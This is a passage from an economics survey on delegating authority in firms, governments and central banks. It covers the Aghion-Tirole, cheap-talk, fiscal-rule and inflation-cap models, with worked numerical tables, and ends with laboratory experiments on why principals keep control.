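In the audit models, the manager already knows the market, so more checking by headquarters can only restrain him. If he has to work to learn about the market, more checking can also discourage him from making the effort. Aghion and Tirole build their theory of authority on this problem. They ask who should hold *formal authority*, the right to decide, and who ends up with *real authority*, effective control over the decision.

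### Who decides when both sides can investigate

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager looks for a project and headquarters can adopt one or none. There are at least three possible projects, and they all look alike until someone investigates. Headquarters learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the manager does with probability *e*. Each side chooses its own probability, and the cost of a higher one, *g_P*(*E*) or *g_A*(*e*), rises at an increasing rate.

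Headquarters earns *B* from its best project, and the manager gets a private benefit *V* from his. On average, headquarters earns α*B* from the manager's best project, and the manager gets β*V* from headquarters' best project. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the two sides' interests match.

Some projects are so bad that nobody would pick one blindly. An uninformed headquarters therefore adopts whatever an informed manager recommends, since α*B* is better than nothing. It has formal authority, but he has real authority. If headquarters is informed, it picks its own favourite and overrules him where they differ. The payoffs are then

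$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E), \qquad u_A = E\beta V + (1-E)\,e V - g_A(e).$$

If headquarters instead gives the manager formal authority, he picks his own favourite whenever he is informed. Headquarters can only suggest a project when he has found nothing. The payoffs become

$$u_P^d = e\,\alpha B + (1-e)\,E B - g_P(E), \qquad u_A^d = e V + (1-e)\,E\beta V - g_A(e).$$

Headquarters' right to overrule the manager weakens his incentive to learn. When headquarters has that right, his marginal gain from a higher *e* is (1 − *E*)*V*, because what he finds is useless to him whenever headquarters is also informed. When he has formal authority, the gain is (1 − β*E*)*V*, which is larger because he gives up only the benefit he would have got from headquarters' suggestion.

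As a numerical example, suppose *B* = *V* = 1 and the two sides favour the same project three times out of four, so α = β = 0.75. The costs are *E*² for headquarters and 0.625*e*² for the manager.

| | Headquarters has formal authority | Manager has formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that headquarters learns the payoffs | 29% | 14% |
| Chance that the manager learns the payoffs | 57% | 71% |
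| Headquarters picks the project | 29% | 4% |
| Manager picks the project | 41% | 71% |
| No project | 31% | 24% |
| Headquarters' payoff | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The manager picks the project more often than headquarters does, even when headquarters has formal authority. Headquarters still gains by giving up that authority, because the manager then works harder and fewer opportunities are missed. If the two sides agreed less than half the time, the loss of control would outweigh this gain.

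Aghion and Tirole also consider which decisions headquarters should delegate when the manager's effort is not a concern. In that case, it should delegate decisions that matter more to the manager than to headquarters, which lets it pay him less or take back authority over something else. Headquarters should keep decisions it already understands well from experience, because the manager's initiative adds little to them.

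### Why an overloaded boss can be useful

In the numerical case, headquarters would do even better if it could credibly promise not to investigate. The manager would then learn the payoffs with probability 0.8, and headquarters would get 0.60. But he has no reason to believe the promise, because if he worked that hard, headquarters could raise its payoff to 0.64 by investigating a little.

Having too many managers to supervise makes the promise believable. Suppose headquarters' cost of investigating depends on its total effort across divisions, and it divides its attention equally among them.

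| Number of divisions | Chance that headquarters learns about each | Chance that each manager learns | Headquarters' payoff per division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 57% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 12% | 71% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 7% | 74% | 0.57 |

Each manager also costs something to employ, which limits how many the firm should have. Aghion and Tirole show that the best number always leaves the boss overloaded, meaning that the last manager would not be worth hiring if the others' effort stayed the same. He is worth hiring partly because he leaves her less time to check on the others, who then work harder. She couldn't get the same effect by promising to take time off, because she would return to work whenever an investigation was worth more to her than the leisure.

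A boss also defers more when a decision is urgent. If a product will soon be obsolete, a long investigation would use up much of its useful life, so the boss checks the proposal briefly and then accepts it. A boss with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters.

These results depend on effort being the main problem. If a manager already knows everything he needs, overloading his boss does not usefully motivate him, and she approves more projects that she would reject if she had time to review them. Aghion and Tirole's evidence is also anecdotal. They mention General Electric in the 1980s, whose corporate office left the mature businesses largely alone under strict budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in high technology, where good performance measures were harder to design.

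### Advice instead of discretion

Headquarters could also keep the decision and ask the manager for advice. Economists call such advice *cheap talk* if sending a message is free, nobody can verify it and the listener can respond however she likes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased adviser will then reveal only which of several ranges the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and corrected it, but the theorem stands.)

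In the standard model, suppose the manager always wants to invest $1 million more than headquarters would (*b* = 0.1). If headquarters believed exact figures, he would add $1 million to each. Headquarters can believe him if he reports only whether the market is weak or strong, with the boundary at $3 million. It then invests the average for the range he reports, $1.5 million for weak or $6.5 million for strong. At the boundary he wants $4 million, which is equally far from both amounts, so he has no reason to lie about which side the market is on.

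Three ranges are impossible at this bias. Each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or $4 million, so that a manager at the boundary doesn't gain by claiming the higher one. With three ranges, the middle one would be $4 million wider than the lowest and the top one $8 million wider. Those differences alone add up to $12 million, more than the $10 million that all three ranges must cover.

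The average loss is the variance of the state within each range, weighted by how often the range occurs:

$$\frac{0.3^3+0.7^3}{12}\approx 0.031.$$

At this bias, full delegation loses only a third as much as advice does, and the best cap loses slightly less than full delegation. The same calculation gives the following losses with advice and with delegation at other biases.

| Bias | Ranges the manager can report | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation | Loss with best cap |
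|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proves a more general version. A principal would rather hand over control than ask for advice, as long as the conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. When the bias *b* is small, the loss is *b*² from delegation and roughly *b*/3 from advice. Halving a small bias therefore cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter, but the loss from advice only to about half.

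In the uniform model, advice beats full delegation only when the bias exceeds 0.289. The threshold is the same for a fixed sum, because a manager with that much bias can't say anything credible. Advice never beats the best cap.

Better channels of communication hardly help. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, compare direct talks with mediation, where a neutral third party makes a non-binding recommendation, and with arbitration, where both sides commit to accept the recommendation. In the standard model, as long as headquarters does what it thinks best after hearing the messages, no way of exchanging them can bring its average loss below *b*(1 − *b*)/3. At *b* = 0.1 this minimum is 0.030, almost the same as the loss with direct advice. Headquarters can reduce its loss substantially only by giving up its freedom to choose how to respond.

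Advice works much better when the adviser has a long-term reputation to protect. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, give the example of British civil servants, who stay in office while governments change. They argue informally that a patient enough adviser would reveal exactly what he knows, so each government could choose the policy it wants. The government's loss would be zero, which no permitted set can achieve with a biased agent.

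Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that giving an agent control over one activity improves his advice about another that the principal still controls, if the two activities are complements. If they are substitutes, his advice gets worse, and the principal should keep control of both.

### When the boss can take authority back

So far, delegation has meant that headquarters can't reverse the manager's choice. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that inside a firm the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so she can delegate only informally, by promising not to interfere. The promise holds only if she would lose more in future dealings by breaking it than she would gain today. In their phrase, a subordinate's decision rights are "loaned, not owned". They also show that what the boss knows affects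 both which decision she would make and how tempted she is to break her promise.

Alonso and Matouschek work out which limits such promises can sustain. In their model, headquarters deals with a new manager each period. The manager recommends a sum, headquarters decides, and later managers can see what happened. If headquarters ever breaks a promise, later managers stop trusting it and give only the vague advice of the cheap-talk model.

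Suppose headquarters promises to approve any recommendation up to the best cap. Any recommendation below the cap reveals the state, so headquarters could gain *b*² today by cutting the sum to what the market warrants. Let δ be the value it places on a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. It keeps its promise if

$$b^2 \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\big(L_{\text{advice}}-L_{\text{cap}}\big),$$

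where the bracket is the extra loss it would suffer in every later period. At *b* = 0.1, this requires δ to be at least 0.31. At *b* = 0.25 it requires 0.60, because the temptation grows faster than the value of the relationship.

Headquarters is not tempted to break the cap, because under this arrangement managers who want more than the cap say only that the market is strong, and the cap is already the average of what headquarters wants in those markets. It is harder for headquarters to keep its promise to approve smaller requests unchanged.

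A headquarters that cares less about the future can still offer a short menu. With a bias of $1 million and δ of about 0.09, it can promise to invest $0.2 million more than it would like after each report. That concession lets managers distinguish three ranges instead of two and lowers the loss from 0.031 to 0.027. Alonso and Matouschek prove that a menu is best whenever headquarters can't credibly concede the full bias. They suggest this may be why a dean lets a department hire either two junior professors or one senior professor, rather than giving it a budget to spend on any mix it likes.

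If headquarters has no credibility, it may do best to transfer the decision irrevocably, such as to a separate company. At *b* = 0.1, its loss is then 0.010, compared with 0.031 if it keeps the decision. But a headquarters that can sustain full delegation inside the firm can also sustain a cap, because the most it can gain by overruling the agent is *b*² in both cases, and the cap gives a smaller loss.

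All of this assumes that later managers can tell when headquarters has broken its word. If they can't see what their predecessors recommended, or can't tell interference from a legitimate change of plan, headquarters has less reason to fear losing their trust.

### Is approval only nominal?

People sometimes say that a board or minister who approves proposals without understanding them has no real control. A later section considers the same claim about people who approve AI systems' proposals.

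For yes-or-no decisions, advice largely leads to the same outcome as delegation. Suppose a project is equally likely to earn headquarters anything from a loss of $10 million to a gain of $10 million, and the manager values every project at $2.5 million more than headquarters does. He recommends every project except those that would lose more than $2.5 million. Headquarters knows this but approves all the projects he recommends, because they earn $3.75 million on average. The same projects go ahead as if he had decided alone, and one in five of them loses money. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on such decisions, likewise finds that when the principal is uninformed, informative advice has the same outcome as delegation.

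When headquarters can amend proposals, its authority has a real effect on decisions, but an uninformed headquarters can do more harm by amending proposals than by approving them unread. A manager who expects headquarters to trim his figure stops giving a precise one, which is why the loss under advice is three times the loss under full delegation at *b* = 0.1.

Headquarters can regain control with little loss by requiring proof, if the manager has it. Suppose the manager in the yes-or-no example can document what a project will earn, and headquarters rejects any project without documents. Managers with profitable projects will provide them, so only projects that lose money arrive undocumented, and headquarters is right to reject those. Aghion and Tirole make a similar point in a footnote. If one of the possible projects would harm headquarters, headquarters can withhold approval until the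 manager shows that he isn't proposing that one, even if it hasn't investigated any projects itself.

Independent information gives headquarters real authority more directly, but it reduces the manager's initiative. If investigating cost headquarters half as much in the example above, headquarters would investigate fully, the manager would stop looking, and headquarters' payoff would fall slightly, from 0.51 to 0.50. Headquarters would gain only if the cost fell further. The manager may also try to keep headquarters uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, he helps it investigate only if β is larger than *e*, so an approver gets the least help from the subordinates whose aims differ most from hers.

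Rival proposals are another source of information. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that a principal can learn everything from two or more biased advisers if the question has several dimensions. In a simple case, one manager wants too much spending on factories but is neutral about advertising, while a colleague wants too much spending on advertising but is neutral about factories. If both know the facts, headquarters can ask each about the budget on which he is neutral. This fails if the two collude, or if every adviser has the same bias about the same budget.

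Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. Suppose *b* = 0.1 and headquarters can only accept the manager's figure or reject it and spend $5 million. If he always proposed exactly what he wanted, headquarters would reject any figure between $5 million and $7 million, because the market would warrant a sum closer to $5 million. In one equilibrium, he therefore settles for $5 million when the market warrants $4–6 million and asks for $9 million when it warrants $6–8 million. Headquarters accepts the $9 million because the market warrants $7 million on average when he asks for it, which is as close to $9 million as to $5 million. Its loss is 0.0153, compared with 0.0100 without a veto.

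A veto that is costly to use may work better. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the manager can start a project without permission and headquarters can stop it later at some expense. Headquarters then intervenes only when it discovers that a lot is at stake, so the manager has more reason to learn than if he needed prior approval. The arrangement is unsuitable if the project does damage before anyone can stop it.

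The number of proposals a boss rejects is a poor measure of her control. As Aghion and Tirole point out, subordinates may not propose what they expect her to refuse. A board that has never voted against its chief executive may be powerless, or he may propose only what he expects it to approve. To tell these two cases apart, an investigator would have to find out which projects he considered and dropped, or compare similar firms whose boards differ in how much they know about the business.

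## Models of limits on governments and central banks

A government that passes a law limiting its own deficits is both principal and agent. It wants future budgets to be prudent when it writes the law, but when a budget comes due, it wants to spend more than the law's drafters would have. By then it also knows better what the money is needed for. Economists call such a change of preference *time inconsistency*, or *present bias* if it comes from giving too much weight to the present. The problem is otherwise the same as the one between headquarters and its manager, with the drafters as the principal and the later government as the agent.

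### When a deficit cap is best

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend, and they apply the same model to governments. Let *g* be spending now, *k* the money left for later and *y* the total. Society's payoff and the government's are

$$\theta U(g)+W(k) \quad\text{and}\quad \theta U(g)+\beta W(k), \qquad g+k\le y.$$

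The state θ, called a taste shock, measures how badly the country needs spending now. Only the government sees it. β is below 1, so the government undervalues the future, and a lower β means a stronger bias. Such a bias can arise because ministers enjoy spending only while they hold office, in which case β is the chance that they will still be in government later.

Suppose a country has $100 billion to divide between this year and next, *U* and *W* are logarithms, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. In an average year (θ = 1), society wants to spend $50 billion now and the government wants to spend $55.6 billion. In the worst emergency (θ = 1.5), society wants to spend $60 billion and the government wants to spend $65.2 billion.

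A government with need θ makes the same choice as an unbiased one with need θ/β. Once θ exceeds 1.2, it therefore wants more than society would want in any emergency, and society has no reason to let it choose. The best cap starts to bind even earlier, at the need θₚ that solves

$$\frac{\theta_p}{\beta}=\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid\theta\ge\theta_p].$$

This rule is the same as the one for headquarters' cap. The left side is the need that would justify what the government wants at the cap. In this example, the rule gives the following limits.

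| β | Best cap on spending now | Government chooses freely when θ is below | Share of years with a free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $57.7 billion | 1.23 | 73% |
| 0.8 | $55.6 billion | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.6 | $51.7 billion | 0.64 | 14% |
| 0.5 | $50.0 billion | none | 0% |

If tax revenue is fixed, a cap on present spending is also a cap on the deficit, or equivalently a minimum level of saving.

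Amador and colleagues prove that a cap alone is the best rule if and only if

$$G(\theta)=F(\theta)+(1-\beta)\,\theta f(\theta)$$

never falls as θ rises to θₚ. Here *F*(θ) is the probability that the need is θ or lower, and *f* is its density. If the density is smooth, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\theta f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)}\ \ge\ -\frac{2-\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

The left side is the percentage change in the density when the need rises by 1%. At β = 0.8 the right side is −6, so the density can fall by up to 6% for each 1% increase in need. At β = 0.5 the limit is 3%. If the density falls faster than that, society gains by also forbidding some intermediate levels of spending, just as headquarters gained from a gap when strong markets were much rarer than weak ones.

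The case for a cap also depends on how bad emergencies can get. The equation for θₚ assumes that needs have an upper bound. Amador and colleagues show in a footnote that without one, full discretion can be best. If needs follow a Pareto distribution (a common model of extreme events) and β is 0.8, this happens when more than one in 32 emergencies of at least a given size is at least twice that size. Wherever society sets the cap, the average need above it then justifies more spending than the cap allows, even after correcting for the government's bias. A country that fears very large wars or pandemics therefore has less reason to adopt a rigid limit.

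In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov correct two other results in the original paper. They show that money burning, such as a fine that benefits nobody, can be part of the best rule when there are only two possible needs, and that it can apply to the greatest needs even when there is a continuum of needs. The proof that a cap is best under the condition on *G* doesn't use either of the two results they correct.

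### Why an inflation cap is best

The central bank in Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, has exactly the same aims as society. Its bias comes only from the order of events. Workers agree on wages in the light of the inflation they expect, *x*, and then the bank chooses actual inflation, π. Inflation above *x* makes labour cheaper and reduces unemployment. In their main example, unemployment and welfare are

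$$u=U+x-\pi, \qquad -\tfrac12\big[u^2+(\pi-\theta)^2\big].$$

*U* is the unemployment rate when inflation is as expected, and θ, which averages zero, is the bank's private information about the cost of inflation. All inflation rates here are measured as deviations from a normal rate.

Once wages are fixed, the bank's best choice of inflation is (*U* + *x* + θ)/2. Workers foresee this, so expected inflation, *x*, rises to *U*, and actual inflation is *U* + θ/2. If the bank could commit in advance, it would choose θ/2. Unemployment is *U* − θ/2 in both cases, so the temptation to surprise people adds *U* to inflation in every state without reducing unemployment.

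Suppose the normal rate is 2% and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −4 to 4. A bank that could commit itself would then choose inflation between 0% and 4%. The formulas of Athey and colleagues give the following results.

| *U* | Average inflation with full discretion | Best inflation cap | Share of states with a free choice | Average inflation under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 63% | 2.5% |
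| 2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 38% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 18% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% |

The cap also helps when it doesn't bind. Workers expect less inflation because of it, so the bank has less reason to inflate in any state. At *U* = 2, this lowers inflation by about 0.8 percentage points in the states where the bank still chooses freely.

A larger *U* makes the bank want more inflation in every state, so it lowers the best cap, just as a larger bias does for a manager. At *U* = 4, the bank would exceed the average rate even when its information called for the least inflation, so a fixed rate is better than letting the bank choose.

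Athey and colleagues prove that the best rule does not depend on the bank's past conduct, provided that (1 − *F*)/*f* always falls and *F*/*f* always rises with the state in this example. Earlier economists expected the best rule to be more complicated, because a rule could treat the bank differently in future depending on what it does today. An employer who withholds an employee's bonus keeps the money, but nobody gains when a central bank loses future discretion that it would have used well. Threatening to remove that discretion can improve the bank's behaviour today, but under the condition the improvement is never worth the loss. When the condition fails, for instance because high states are much rarer than low ones, a rule that depends on past conduct can do better.

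History may also matter when today's inflation depends on what people expect for the future. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2014) study a model of this kind in their slides, *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy in a New Keynesian Model with Private Information*. They report that an inflation target that depends on past events can do as well as the best possible rule, and that the bank doesn't lose all its discretion in the long run.

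### When needs persist from year to year

When a government's spending needs are unrelated from one year to the next, the best fiscal rule is a new cap every year. But high needs often persist, as in a recession or war, and *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) shows that this rule is no longer best in that case. Society can then discourage false claims of an emergency by setting too loose a limit for the year after high spending.

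The threat of a looser spending limit next year deters a government from overspending today. A government with little need to spend today expects little need next year, and a loose limit does the most harm when need is low. The government wants to avoid that harm because, until next year's need arises, it still wants next year's budget to be prudent.

Halac and Yared give a three-period example with a low need of 2, a high need of 3, β = 0.6 and a yearly discount factor of 0.9. If each year's need also has an 80% chance of continuing into the next, the best limit for the year after a true report of high need is about 54% of the remaining money. Raising that limit by one percentage point harms an honest government very little, because 54% was already right for it. It harms a government that lied nearly five times as much, because 54% was already too high for the need it expects.

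The best rule set at the outset therefore depends on the whole history of needs. During a long emergency, it alternates between large and small relaxations, and the government can eventually reach the maximum debt it can repay. If each government can instead rewrite the rule for its own year, the best it can do is set a debt limit based on current debt and last year's need. Under this simpler rule, the government builds up assets in the long run when interest rates equal society's discount rate.

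The more elaborate rule requires a legislature to keep a loose limit when everyone would prefer a tighter one. Most legislatures can amend a budget law before the next fiscal year, so the simple debt limit is the more realistic prediction.

### When the government can break the limit

A sovereign government can also ignore its limit and accept the consequences. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, Halac and Yared (2022) assume that the only sanction is a penalty of limited size that hurts society as well as the government.

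The standard model shows how this loosens a cap. If the right amount of borrowing is anywhere from $0 to $10 billion and the bias is $2.5 billion, the best cap is again $7.5 billion. In the greatest need, the government wants $12.5 billion, so it respects this cap only if the penalty hurts it at least as much as being $5 billion short. If the penalty *P* is weaker, the best cap is the lowest one that the government will always respect,

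$$c=1+b-\sqrt{P}.$$

For a penalty equivalent to a shortfall of $4 billion (*P* = 0.16), the cap is $8.5 billion. With a tighter cap, the government would break the limit in the neediest years, and society would suffer both the overspending and the penalty. Raising that tighter cap slightly would mean that in some of those years society suffers only the overspending.

The calculation changes if the neediest years are rare. Suppose that once in a century a disaster justifies borrowing $20 billion. In that year the government would respect only a cap of $18.5 billion or more, and a cap that high would never restrain it in ordinary years. Keeping the cap at $8.5 billion and letting the government break it in the disaster gives an average loss of 0.046, against 0.062 with the higher cap. (The law could also permit exactly $20 billion here, since no government would want that much in an ordinary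 year, but this works less well when there are many levels of need between ordinary years and disasters.) Halac and Yared find that letting the government break the limit in years of great need is best if and only if penalties are weak and such years are rare, so an occasional breach doesn't prove that a rule is badly designed.

They also find that the best rule imposes either no penalty or the largest feasible one. Under a condition on the distribution of needs, this rule is a deficit limit with the largest feasible penalty for any breach, however small.

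If no outside body can impose a penalty, enforcement depends on later governments, and the penalty is a temporary period of overspending. In an earlier version, *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement*, Halac and Yared (2017) describe this penalty as a limit on surpluses. Discipline returns once a government has respected that limit. An observer would have trouble telling the penalty from the collapse of the rule.

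### Rules on instruments, rules on outcomes and overrides

A central bank controls its interest rate but only influences inflation. A law can limit the interest rate itself (an *instrument* rule) or the resulting inflation (a *target* rule). *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* (Halac and Yared, 2022) compares the two, again with penalties that hurt both sides. In each case, the best rule sets a threshold and imposes the worst available penalty for crossing it. The target rule is better if and only if the agent is well enough informed.

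An instrument rule prevents the bank from acting on its forecast whenever the rule binds, whereas a target rule lets the bank use its forecast but may punish it for bad luck. Suppose the law limits inflation to 3% and the bank aims for 2%. If its forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, inflation will exceed the limit about 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it will do so about 16% of the time. Raising the limit to 4% would reduce accidental breaches to about 2% again, but it would also let the bank aim higher without much risk. A tolerance band on outcomes therefore has to be wider, and so restrains the bank less, when forecasts are worse.

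Halac and Yared find that a hybrid rule does better than a rule based only on the instrument or only on the outcome. The hybrid limits the instrument but relaxes that limit whenever the outcome meets the target. A central bank that stays within the stricter limit isn't penalized if bad luck makes it miss the target. If it trusts its forecast, it can exceed that limit, but it is then held accountable for meeting the target.

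In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann (1992) considers a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can override him, but doing so adds to its loss. The banker follows his own judgment after small shocks. After large ones, he sets inflation just close enough to what the government wants that it has no reason to override him. If the government's loss is the squared distance from the inflation it wants and an override adds 4 to it, he can stay up to 2 percentage points away. The government never overrides him, but its power to do so determines policy after large shocks.

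This arrangement creates a band around what the government would choose. The band moves with the shock, so the arrangement requires the government to see the shock for itself. Lohmann's model therefore explains how to combine a credible policy with flexibility in emergencies, but not how to control a banker who has information the government lacks.

### Caps, tolerance bands and explanations

These models give the most support to a hard cap, provided that the bias runs in one direction, the conditions on the distribution hold and someone can enforce the limit. They give much weaker support to a band whose floor and cap both constrain the agent. Athey and colleagues offer a rationale for inflation targets by showing that a range can achieve the same result as an inflation cap, but the bottom of their range is the lowest rate the bank would choose anyway, so it never constrains the bank. A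 floor and a cap both matter if, for example, the agent overreacts to news in both directions. None of these models of a one-sided temptation implies that a band should extend equally far above and below its target.

Some inflation targets require a central bank to explain itself publicly when inflation leaves the band. In a summary accompanying the 2004 working paper, Athey and colleagues similarly suggest that a bank that knows nothing the public doesn't should follow a simple rule, but could deviate by more than a set amount if it explained why. They don't model this arrangement, and in their model such a bank should have no discretion.

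How much an explanation could achieve depends on whether anyone can check it. If an outside body verifies it before allowing the deviation, the arrangement is the audit-based escape clause that Halac and Yared study. An explanation that nobody can verify, and that does not directly affect the agent's payoff, is cheap talk. The embarrassment of having to explain could act as a mild penalty, but the optimal penalty in the limited-enforcement model is the largest one available.

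A central bank's explanations might carry more weight if outsiders could check them against later evidence. Athey and colleagues note that if the public gets a noisy signal, after the bank has acted, of what the bank knew, the best rule may make the bank's future treatment depend on that signal. They cite Sleet (2001), who finds that this is worthwhile when the signal is precise enough. If a bank had to publish the forecasts behind its decision, outsiders could compare them with later data. But none of these models supports a duty merely to write a letter, with no check on its contents and no consequence for a poor answer.

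## Laboratory experiments on authority

In the models, a principal gives up control whenever doing so raises her expected payoff, and an agent works as hard as his own payoff justifies. Economists test both assumptions by paying people to play the two roles.

### Principals keep control when it costs them

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game and ran it mainly with students in Zurich. Of 35 face-down cards, one is best for the principal, another is best for the agent, and 33 are worth nothing. One more card lies face up and pays each player 10 points, so nobody gains by picking blindly. The principal starts each round with authority and can hand it to the agent, but cannot take it back during that round. Each player can then pay 25*E*² points for a probability *E* of seeing all the cards. The player without authority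 recommends a card, and the player with authority chooses one. Subjects played ten rounds with changing partners.

A player's own favourite card pays him or her 40 points. The four treatments differ in what each player earns from the other's favourite.

| Principal earns from agent's favourite | Agent earns from principal's favourite | Predicted handovers | Actual handovers | Principal's average profit if she kept control | If she handed it over |
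|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Random mistakes can't explain these results, even though any mistake counts as too little delegation when theory predicts that everyone will hand over control. Principals chose wrongly about 15% of the time when they should have kept control and about 60% of the time when they should have given it up, although the second mistake cost them more.

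The profit columns compare principals who made different choices and may have differed in other ways, so Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected the agent to search. Based on those expectations, principals who kept control would have earned more by delegating in 68% of cases in the third treatment and 92% in the fourth. Practice helped only a little. In the last 25 rounds of a 50-round version with a larger gain from delegating, principals delegated 56.5% of the time.

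Principals' reluctance to delegate seems to come partly from a dislike of being overruled. A principal who has delegated earns the same from the agent's favourite card whether or not she saw the cards. Yet principals who had seen their own best card and watched the agent choose another were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had seen nothing. When Fehr and colleagues stopped principals from searching after delegating, so they could not be overruled, the delegation rate was 67%. It was 41% in a comparable treatment where overruling was possible, even though delegating paid better in the second treatment.

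Fehr and colleagues attribute this reluctance to delegate to regret, because an overruled principal knows what she could have had. Subjects who turned down more gambles in a separate task also delegated less, which fits that explanation. But principals still chose not to delegate in a third of decisions when they couldn't be overruled, so regret can't fully explain their reluctance.

### The value of deciding for oneself

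Keeping control and delegating are also different gambles, and a principal might choose one only because she prefers its odds. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate the value of the right to decide from the value of the gamble. Each principal stated the lowest effort by the agent at which she would delegate. At that effort, she should be indifferent between keeping control and delegating.

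Keeping control and giving it up then each amount to a gamble with known prizes and odds. Later in the session, the experimenters offered the same person both gambles without any decision right attached, and measured how much certain money she considered each one worth. If she had cared only about money, the two amounts would have been equal. On average, subjects valued the gamble that came from giving up control about 17% more, which is the compensation they required for letting someone else decide. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of subjects valued the decision right itself.

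In the card game's fourth treatment, theory predicted that principals would gain about 10% by delegating. A premium of 17% could explain why principals refused a gain of that size. But principals who delegated earned 45% more than those who did not, and a 17% premium is too small to explain refusing that much, unless the principals who refused failed to notice the difference.

People might value control because they want power over others, independence from others, or self-reliance. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira tested these motives in France and Japan. Subjects in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only significant motive.

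### Effort with and without authority

In the card game, players with authority searched more than was profitable. When each player earned only 20 points from the other's favourite card, principals who kept control bought a 66% chance of seeing the cards on average. Given how much they expected the agent to search, 55% would have been most profitable.

Players without authority searched about the right amount on average, but agents without authority chose zero effort in 29% to 50% of cases, depending on the treatment. Raising the chance of seeing the cards from zero to 5% costs only 0.06 points, so zero effort makes sense only for someone who is certain that the other player will see them.

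In a further treatment, the computer decided at random who had authority, and agents searched about as much as when the principal had decided. So these agents don't seem to have been punishing the principal for keeping control. Fehr and colleagues again suggest regret as the explanation, since an agent who searches and is then overruled has wasted his effort.

The results support the basic trade-off in Aghion and Tirole's model, because agents searched more when they had authority. The results give less support to the idea that an overloaded boss motivates her subordinates by checking less. The model predicts that an agent who expects the principal to search ten percentage points less will search six points more himself, but agents in the experiment searched only 1.6 points more. This estimate is only indirect evidence about overload, because it comes from comparing agents with different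 expectations, and Fehr and colleagues did not vary the principal's workload.

### Asking the agent or letting him decide

In the card game, both sides have to search for information. *Authority and communication in the laboratory* (Lai and Lim, 2012) gives the agent the information from the start. The principal either lets the agent decide or keeps the decision and listens to the agent's cheap talk.

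In one of the experiment's two games, the agent's favourite action was always the principal's least favourite, but the two agreed about the other three actions. The principal could safely take advice about those three, whereas full delegation would give her the worst outcome. As predicted, principals almost always kept authority and agents told the truth.

The other game dropped the harmful action and changed the agent's payoffs so that he would always claim the state was the one where interests agreed. His advice should then be worthless, and the principal should do better by delegating. More principals delegated than asked for advice, but a substantial fraction still kept authority. Lai and Lim suggest that these principals expected some agents to be less than fully strategic and to reveal something useful.

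In the first game, the principal could have done just as well by delegating the choice and forbidding the harmful action, but the experiment didn't include that option. An experiment that allows only full delegation or none can therefore make people seem more attached to control than they are.

### Letting the principal choose the permitted set

Few experiments let the principal choose limits on the agent's discretion. The closest test of the theory is *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), an experiment with 466 subjects in Amsterdam. It has three projects, A, B and C, and four possible states, and only the agent sees which state has occurred. In three of the states, both players want the same project, a different one in each. In the fourth, their interests conflict, and the principal earns 120 points from A, 80 from B and 10 from C,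 while the agent earns 10, 80 and 120.

Banning C works like a cap. It stops the agent from choosing C when interests conflict, but also rules out C in the state where both players want it. The ban becomes more useful as conflict becomes more likely, and if conflict is very likely, the principal should permit only A. The table shows what principals did in the last ten of 20 rounds. The points in brackets are a principal's average earnings, calculated from the payoffs, if she permits all three projects, A and B, or only A, and the agent always does what pays him most.

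| Chance of conflict | Permitted all three | Permitted two | Permitted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66% (72.5) | 29% (67.5) | 5% (50.0) |
| 40% | 14% (60.0) | 64% (70.0) | 23% (64.0) |
| 60% | 13% (43.3) | 45% (73.3) | 42% (82.7) |

Principals granted less discretion when conflict was more likely, as Holmström's theory predicts, but they were less good at finding the best limit. At a 60% chance of conflict, more than half granted too much discretion, and those who permitted A and B gave up about 9 points.

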